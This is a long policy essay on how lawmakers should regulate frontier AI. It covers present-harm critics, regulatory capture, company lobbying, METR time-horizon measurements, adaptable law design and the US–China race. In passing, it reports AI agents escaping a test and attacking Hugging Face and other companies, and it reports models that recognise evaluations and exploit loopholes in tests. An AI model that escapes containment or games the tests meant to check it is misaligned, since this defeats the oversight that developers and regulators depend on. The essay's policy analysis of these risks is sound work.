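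American drug law offers an example of harm from waiting to legislate. The 1906 law punished false labels but did not require anyone to test a medicine for safety. Reformers put a stronger bill before Congress in 1933, and it stalled for five years. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid antibacterial drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that it had dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. Congress passed the stronger law in 1938.

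Officials in 1937 had to use a labeling rule against a poison, much as California is now using a law on business practices against escaped AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage on the early internet, when teenagers could shut down major websites. The comparison with drugs is limited, because a company could test a medicine on animals in 1937, whereas nobody has an equally good test for a frontier model. But Congress also had the chance to learn from a disaster that killed about 100 people, and lawmakers who wait for similar proof about AI are assuming that the first AI disaster will be no larger.

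## The case for putting present harms first

Some of the people who most distrust warnings that superintelligence could destroy humanity want strict AI laws because of what AI companies are already doing to workers, artists, children and people judged by software. They also suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them.

### The reply to the pause letter

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned in a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" that large language models produce fluent text without understanding it. Google had hired Gebru in 2018 to assess bias in digital tools, but it rejected this research, and the dispute led to her departure, according to *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina*, a September 2026 report from Argentina's MDZ.

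Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), published the four women's reply to the pause letter on March 31, 2023. The women called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and listed harms it had left out: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data to make products that enriched a few, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They also objected to writing about software as if it had a will of its own, because "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

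They supported the letter's call for watermarking and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, but they did not want academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as immigrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems.

Parts of the reply are weaker now, because it is much harder to call powerful AI imaginary when agents have broken into companies and AI has proved famous theorems. The point about accountability still holds. *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), an essay on the Turkish news site Bianet, objects that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products and advertises those products as superhuman. OpenAI's staff chose how to test and contain the agents that attacked Hugging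 Face, so California's attorney general sued the company.

### The argument in 2026

Gebru and Bender have not softened their criticism of AI companies. Bender said that when companies say AI they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). According to MDZ, Gebru thinks OpenAI uses mathematical advances to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about superintelligence. She complained that politicians rely on press releases instead of consulting mathematicians, and that Bernie Sanders's bills are badly drafted because they follow the announcements ever more quickly.

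Gebru has a point about drafting, since Sanders and Greg Casar had to narrow their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. But the mathematical results are real, and some of the people most alarmed by them are mathematicians.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group founded in 2017, makes a broader economic case. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, its co-director, Myers West (2026), told the Senate Banking Committee on June 11 that the public was carrying the risks of AI companies' race. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. Some of the borrowing behind the boom is held by separate legal entities, so it does not appear on the companies' balance sheets. AI companies also invest in and buy from one another, so one developer's disappointing revenue could hurt many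 firms. Myers West asked Congress to relieve the pressure on household budgets, oversee AI firms and stop what she considered an early bailout of the industry.

A senator can act on present harms without any opinion about superintelligence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommends established methods of risk assessment, according to the institute's November summary. Engineers already use such methods on aircraft and nuclear plants, where they can study how parts fail, but the methods are harder to apply to a model whose makers cannot fully explain its behavior.

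These critics also believe talk of extinction distracts lawmakers. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, argues that treating superintelligence as destiny puts it above democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability. The evidence that talk of extinction is a distraction is weak. In online experiments with more than 10,000 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make participants worry less about immediate harms. Lawmakers might still be distracted because they have less time than the participants, but Congress has passed a law on sexual deepfakes and none on frontier models.

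### What they want, and what legislators have enacted

The four critics of 2023 wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when content is synthetic, and be accountable for what their products generate. Unions and advocacy groups have also sought protections for particular groups of people. In a 2026 letter led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and others, 40 organizations warned Congress that employers' use of AI could endanger workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). In June a coalition that included AI Now opposed the Great American AI Act, partly because it would have stopped states from protecting children. The coalition liked some of the draft, including its transparency rules for the largest developers, according to Demand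 Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). But it wanted Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it", according to the copy published by Check My Ads.

California has acted on two of these demands. Since January 2026, its training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used, including whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. However, an artist may not be able to tell from a summary whether a company used a particular picture, and the law does not require companies to disclose a model's design.

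The state's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on the same day. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is software if users might mistake it for a person, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Families can therefore enforce this law themselves, whereas only the state attorney general can enforce SB 53.

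Legislators have done much less for people subject to automated decisions. Colorado replaced its law on hiring and lending software with a weaker one, and the European Commission proposed delaying similar rules. Employers and lenders have lobbyists to complain about the cost of checking such software.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that suit it at the public's expense. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules because such rules keep out new competitors. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission accused AI companies of this kind of capture. An industry can also capture policy by getting weak rules, or none, and this is what critics who put present harms first mostly fear.

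Wei, Ezell and colleagues investigated both possibilities in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and Britain. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

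The table shows the channels of industry influence that the experts named most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which risks and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers through money and access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or publishing only flattering ones |
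| Status | 7 | Policymakers deferring to executives as experts or celebrities |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policymakers through the press |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of them said barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most did not think the industry had already captured US policy. The sample was only 17 experts, interviewed before any US state had passed a frontier law. But their main fear fits what happened afterward, since Congress has still not passed a frontier law and the state laws left out most of the strictest proposals.

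In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles about the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 examples of tactics they associate with capture. The most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and evasion or disputed readings of laws such as those on copyright and privacy. The count covers the tactics journalists report and doesn't measure how often those tactics work. Treating the innovation argument as a sign of capture also seems harsh, because plenty of people with no stake in an AI company believe it.

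Opponents of regulation use the idea too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry will depend on the expertise of dominant companies, which have their own interests. This is a reason to hire independent experts rather than wait, because doing nothing may be what a company's lobbyists want. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out rivals.

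### What companies ask for in private

Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI is the clearest case. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate to license powerful models. A month later, TIME published a document showing that in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied EU officials against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since Altman wanted licenses only for models above a certain level of capability. Still, the senators did not hear about OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels when he asked them for regulation.

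OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign network that wants light federal rules, and Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than what Dario Amodei called for in his own essay. Three weeks before the letter "Pacing the Frontier", expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near some danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The employees who signed the letter did not necessarily approve of this, and some may have signed because of it.

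Lobbying spending has also grown. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

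Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). From July to September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI another $1.53 million, according to company filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's nine-month total was $5.64 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026).

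These totals do not show what the companies wanted. Amba Kak, AI Now's other co-director, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry, PYMNTS reported. But OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying covered safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Companies would need that protection to slow down together. Anthropic gave $40 million to a campaign network that wants stronger safeguards. A lawmaker would learn more about a company's aims from the amendments its lobbyists request than from their fees.

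### What a slowdown would do for the companies

Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added that none of the companies supporting Amodei's September essay had named a model it would delay.

A coordinated slowdown could let the leading company keep its lead and save all the companies money on training. A law requiring practices that a company already follows would cost that company little and its rivals more. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. He is also skeptical of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, he notes, so an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that would eventually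 apply to join the company. Congress could reduce this problem by charging developers a fee to fund good salaries for evaluators, and by requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they had inspected.

The companies would also lose money. Releasing a model later delays its sales, investors have paid for rapid growth, and a rival that refused to slow down could catch up. Employees who own shares would lose money too. OpenAI delayed its access to a great deal of money by postponing its stock listing, although it may have had reasons other than safety. Anthropic went ahead with its listing but later decided to postpone training a flagship model, which answers TechRadar's complaint in one case.

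The chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed the employees' letter, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Their companies were behind, so they should have opposed the appeals if the main purpose was to lock in the leaders' advantage. Their support is only modest evidence against that charge, because the letter asked nobody to slow down and Musk promised nothing specific.

A speaker's stake in a claim is a reason to rely less on their word, particularly when nobody else can check it, but it does not make the claim false. Lawmakers can check part of the claim about danger. Hugging Face was a victim of the July attack, and Hinton and Bengio do not run AI companies. Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he resigned from Anthropic.

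A company's interest is a much better reason to distrust its proposed remedy than to distrust its warning. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer a law that barely affects his own company. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but would not let the industry design its own regulation. Legislators can likewise take the warning seriously, write the bill themselves, and ask which of its requirements the companies supporting it do not already meet.

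### One law for both

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the conflict between people concerned with immediate harms and people concerned with powerful future AI as apparent, and say media coverage, open letters and social media had made it more prominent. Some groups from the two sides now work together. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, which both campaign on frontier risks, signed the 2026 letter on workers alongside several unions, according to the Economic Policy Institute. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Gebru and her colleagues had attacked, added its name in May.

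One provision of the EU's AI Act can serve both groups. It requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty could therefore apply both to a chatbot that contributed to a teenager's suicide and to a group of agents that shut down a power grid. The suicide would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the narrower definition in California, New York and Illinois.

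If a state copied the European definition, officials might receive so many reports about ordinary products that they would miss one about an escaped AI agent. The EU's Code of Practice reduces this risk by setting its shortest reporting deadline for disruptions of critical infrastructure.

Legislators could also protect whistleblowers whatever kind of harm they report. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed American Leadership in AI Act would create protections for AI whistleblowers, according to an American Action Forum list of bills. If Congress drafted those protections broadly enough, they could cover both a researcher who reports that a product discriminates and one who reports that agents have escaped from a test.

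## Can legislation keep up with AI?

Many of the AI rules lawmakers have proposed depend on what the newest models can do, because they use a compute threshold, a safety test or a list of dangerous abilities. If models change faster than Congress can amend these rules, the rules may be out of date before they apply. A rule that protects whistleblowers does not have this problem and will make as much sense in five years as it does now. Advocates of a halt would stop AI development while governments write the law, and some opponents of regulation would rely on older, more general laws.

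### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and two colleagues edited a 2011 book on the pacing problem, the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. Marchant thought this happens because lawmakers write statutes as if technology stood still, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those statutes have become slower. If he is right, a country could narrow the gap without slowing the technology, by writing more adaptable laws or speeding up its institutions.

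David Collingridge, a British scholar, had described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can easily change its course but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, since a Parliament that had acted quickly on the commission's advice would have regulated dust and missed the car's more serious harms.

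The dilemma only partly applies to AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it overnight, which is impossible with a road network. But once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies.

### How fast lawmakers move

| Law | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 39 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Duties apply to new models, August 2025 | 26 |
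| SB 53 (California) | Introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 |
| US federal frontier law | Pause letter, March 2023 | None by early December 2026 | 44 so far |

SB 53 looks quick partly because Scott Wiener had spent much of 2024 on SB 1047. California took 23 months, counting from the introduction of that earlier bill.

Congress can move much faster than it has on AI. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request. In 2026 the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act went from introduction to signature in about three months. The frontier AI bills go through the same procedure, but their sponsors have not agreed on what they should contain, so a faster procedure would not help much.

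Even after enactment, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If its sponsors introduced it in January 2027 and it became law in nine months, as California's SB 53 did, most of its measures would take effect in the spring of 2029.

### How METR measures AI's speed

The most widely quoted measure of AI's speed is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Nguyen and Fithian describe how METR measures it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR collected 228 software tasks, some as simple as looking up a fact, and paid engineers to do them while being timed, usually with about four attempts per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate. AI models then tried each task several times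 without help, and a program scored the results.

From those scores METR fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) equals α/β. Every time α rises by β, the horizon doubles. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, however long the model itself took.

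In 2025, METR found that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is roughly 400 times GPT-4's horizon, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

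METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the timings were consistently off by as much as engineers usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The longest horizons are the least certain because METR has few very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

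The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that growth has been exponential.

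A more serious objection is that METR's tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledged: a program must be able to score each task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves other agents. METR's November update added tasks that need more judgment, with mixed results. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

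Developers' own records are consistent with this. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that AI reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. But the records also show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The fit is crude, with only two points for each month, but it suggests that METR's tasks are a poor guide to what AI can do in real research and a much better guide to how fast it is improving.

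*Think Fast* (2026) gives the slowest estimate. It tested models without letting them write out their reasoning first. Their time horizons doubled every 373 days and had reached only about three minutes with GPT-5.5. Human monitors can read a model's reasoning only when it is written out, so the slower figure is the relevant one for some safety questions.

### What an 18-month delay allows

The number of times horizons double during a delay is the delay divided by the doubling time. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, horizons would double 5 times during the SAFE AI Act's 18 months, making them 32 (2^5) times as long.

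| Measure | Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks since 2024, as revised in January 2026 | 89 days | 6.2 | about 70 times |
| METR's tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 5 | 32 times |
| OpenAI's research tasks, crude fit | 5 months | 3.6 | about 12 times |
| METR's tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 2.6 | about 6 times |
| No written-out reasoning | 373 days | 1.5 | about 3 times |

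If the faster trend continued, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 864 hours, about five months of full-time work. At the seven-month pace, it would grow to about four weeks of work. Nobody has tested models on tasks that long, and Nguyen and Fithian doubt that METR can easily extend its method much beyond 30 hours.

Neither 32 nor 6 measures danger, because harm depends on what a model can reach, who is using it and how well defended the target is. A model with a long horizon may do little damage if it has no internet connection, and a much weaker model could help a poisoner with a single good answer. A horizon can also grow tenfold without making any new attack possible, and a small further improvement may then make one possible.

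A 50% success rate is useless to an airline but may be good enough for a hacker, who can try again. If attempts were independent, a hacker with even odds would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. Retrying helps less than that in practice, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either solved a task on every attempt or failed on every attempt, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

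### When a slow law is fast enough

It is tempting to compare 39 months for the AI Act with 3.6 months for a doubling and conclude that the law must lose. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show why this does not follow. They define a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap between AI capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster, regardless of how long a single legislative response takes. Even if AI changes more often than lawmakers can respond, the gap may not widen, because existing restrictions may already cover a change or a developer may postpone a release until the response is ready.

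If capability rises by one unit every 3.6 months and lawmakers respond only every 18 months, capability rises by five units between responses. If each new law adds five units of control, the gap grows by five units before each law and then returns to its original size. This is safe if the original safeguards had more than five units to spare; otherwise, there is a dangerous period before every new law. Lawmakers who cannot act faster can therefore still help by making each law stricter than current models require.

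Requiring approval before release would also give officials time to catch up, but it would not help them with dangers that arise during testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The units in this example are imaginary. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that there is no common scale for capability and control, and that their equations are not evidence that AI is advancing faster than its safeguards. The gap between capability and control can be safe for a while even as it widens, or already dangerous even if it stays constant. Their analysis refutes one argument for despair, but it gives lawmakers no reason to relax.

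### Whether to wait for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). AI systems improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

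This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that he expected a technology's effects to become clearer over time. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release, and lawmakers who wait for better evidence may not get it.

Some of the evidence already exists, but companies control it. In November METR's investigators concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. However, thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending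 and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Legislators cannot judge between these explanations without the redacted pages.

People who want to wait worry most about the harm a wrong rule could do, and the encryption controls of the 1990s show that this harm can be serious. Responding to this kind of argument in 2025, Stephen Casper and two colleagues argued that a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates may never collect any, and that industries such as tobacco have used calls for more research to delay regulation.

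Both sides have a point, and they disagree less about particular rules. A duty to report escaped AI agents would cost little, be easy to repeal and produce evidence. A permanent ban would do great harm if it turned out to be a mistake, so lawmakers need much stronger evidence for it. OpenAI now says the law should require developers to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Even Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules. Few people with a serious position on AI think lawmakers should wait before requiring companies to disclose more.

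### Laws designed to change

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Lawmakers have several ways of doing this.

#### Delegation to an agency

A legislature can set a goal and let an agency write and revise the details. In the 2008 bank rescue, for example, the Treasury asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets, but the law also let it buy any other financial instrument that the secretary considered necessary for stability. Eleven days after President George W. Bush signed the law, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, which it could do without going back to Congress. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a narrower power to change the compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

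Agencies can be slow as well. The US Commerce Department needed more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule under Biden's order.

The U.S. Supreme Court has made it riskier for Congress to delegate decisions to agencies. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* precedent, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. For example, the July FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control." If the Commerce Department decided that the term covered AI agents that leave a test environment, a company could ask a judge to read it more narrowly, and the judge would not have to defer to the department.

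Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, but when members write the law, they have to guess which terms will need updating.

#### Thresholds that officials can revise

A compute threshold is only a number, so it is easy to revise if the law allows it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Biden's order set its threshold of 10^26 operations 37 months ago. If Epoch AI's rate has held, developers can now match the models that threshold was meant to cover with about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is one twenty-fifth as many and below the EU's threshold.

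Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to cover every model as capable as the ones they worried about in 2023, which would bring in many more developers each year. They would have to raise it to watch only the leaders, and the one-way thresholds in the July FRONTIER Act would commit Congress to that approach.

Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to a model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. One of these is letting a model use more compute when answering, which training-compute thresholds do not cover.

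#### Duties that depend on ability

Lawmakers could instead attach duties to what a model can do, as companies do in their "if-then" commitments. A rule for any model that gives serious help with a biological weapon does not go out of date when algorithms improve, but it depends on accurate tests. If a law had imposed duties on every model with a time horizon above 20 hours, nobody could have established whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Developers also need to know their duties before they train a model, when there is nothing to test.

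thezvi, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has suggested another yardstick, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. It has the advantage of being a single number that a developer can track over many years. But it says little about any particular dangerous skill, and a regulator would have to make every company use the same test text.

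The best arrangement is probably to use compute to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide which duties apply. The EU partly does this through the AI Office's power to designate smaller models.

#### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to review the law, but they may do so carelessly or let a useful law lapse. Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers from the Patriot Act of 2001 with modest changes, and let the 1994 assault weapons ban expire in 2004.

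A sunset clause would work badly in a law that takes effect after a long delay. If a three-year law had an 18-month delay before its main duties began, it would apply in full for only 18 months, and legislators would have little evidence when they voted on renewing it. A sunset clause works better for a rule that limits what other lawmakers can do. Under the Great American AI Act, for example, the states would have regained their powers after three years if Congress had done nothing.

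#### Emergency powers

Emergency orders are the only one of these methods that can match the pace of AI. A provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, and at the current rate AI time horizons would grow by about a third in that period. But emergency orders depend on officials noticing the danger and being willing to act. Officials can also act without any published standard, as they did in June with the export controls on Anthropic's models. Emergency powers are therefore a useful backup but a poor substitute for rules that companies can read in advance.

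### What European experts expect

The European experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) cared more about enforcement than about clever drafting. In 2024, the researchers ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreements among experts. They invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, 29 people in all. Most questions asked them to rate a statement from 1 to 5 and explain their answer.

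In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, and 86% considered that undesirable. About a third thought the AI Act's risk-based approach was likely to last, a quarter thought it unlikely, and the rest chose the middle of the scale.

In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the act flexible enough to deal with new developments.

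| Feature | Rated somewhat or very important |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 84% |
| Updates through delegated and implementing acts | 78% |
| A definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology | 61% |
| The risk-based approach | 61% |
| Supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes | 50% |

In the same round, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. Some respondents questioned the idea of a race between law and technology. One argued that regulation sets the values that new technologies must meet, not the other way around. Another pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and many people still thought it was rushed.

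The survey is weak evidence about whether governments will keep up. It had only 22 respondents, so each accounts for almost five percentage points, and only two worked in industry. They also answered before the AI Act came into force and long before the Hugging Face attack. Their preference for resources is more persuasive, because each of the adaptable designs needs competent officials to revise a threshold, run a test or issue an order. In the United States, the House bill that would make CAISI permanent authorizes $20 million a year for that work. According to OpenAI, its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, 33 researchers working 250 days a year would use about $20 million worth.

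### What would settle the question

How much time lawmakers have depends largely on whether AI's progress on checkable tasks carries over to the judgment that AI research needs. If it does not, the 3.6-month figure describes only part of what AI can do, and lawmakers may have years to get their rules right. If it does, and AI speeds up its own development, even a law that passes in nine months and takes effect immediately could already be badly out of date. Developers could help answer this question within a year or two by all publishing the same measurements of how well AI does in their own research. So far they use different methods and keep some of the most important results secret.

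The pace of legislation would be easier to measure than the pace of AI. For each serious AI incident, researchers could record whether any existing duty covered it, how long officials took to find out, and how long legislators took to close the gap. SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, which happened less than seven months after the law took effect. If most serious incidents in 2027 and 2028 also fall outside the laws in force, that will be good evidence that legislation is not keeping up. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois could provide evidence that it can keep up by correcting their shared definition of a critical safety incident before the next escape.

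## Can one country act while others do not?

Even a law that kept up with AI would bind only the companies within one government's reach. The leading developers are American and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese, so in Washington the debate over acting alone is mostly about China. Mike Johnson said in September that an emergency session of Congress on AI would let China win the race. After a summit with President Xi Jinping later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Others think that an out-of-control AI would endanger both countries, and that rivals who share a danger can agree on limits.

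Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Whether AI fits depends on how a government weighs a lead against the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that being ahead is worth 10 units to a country, that a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000, and that racing while the other side holds back raises the chance of catastrophe by r. Racing is then the better choice only if 1,000r is less than 10, so r must be below 1%. If r is higher, a government would rather slow down, provided it can be sure that its rival is doing the same.

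The numbers are invented, but they show why two officials with the same opinion of China can reach opposite conclusions. Trump, who called an AI takeover a hoax, in effect puts r at zero. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk would probably put r well above 1%, and would look for a way to check on the Chinese.

### The race argument

The case against acting alone has three premises: a lead over China matters, rules would slow American developers enough for them to lose it, and China would not slow down in return.

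Estimates of the US lead over China vary. Trump claimed "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in May that models with published weights, the best of which are Chinese, trail the leaders by a few months at most. The gap in chips looks wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

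Bessent also called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is plausible, since whoever has the better model can find and repair software flaws first, but a lead does little to protect a country from its own laboratories. The worst known AI attack of 2026 came from an American developer's agents. Hugging Face analyzed it with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

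There is little evidence for the second premise. The companies that the EU and California already regulate have kept releasing models quickly. The harshest American intervention so far, the export controls of June, kept Anthropic's newest models from the public for 18 days, and Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in November.

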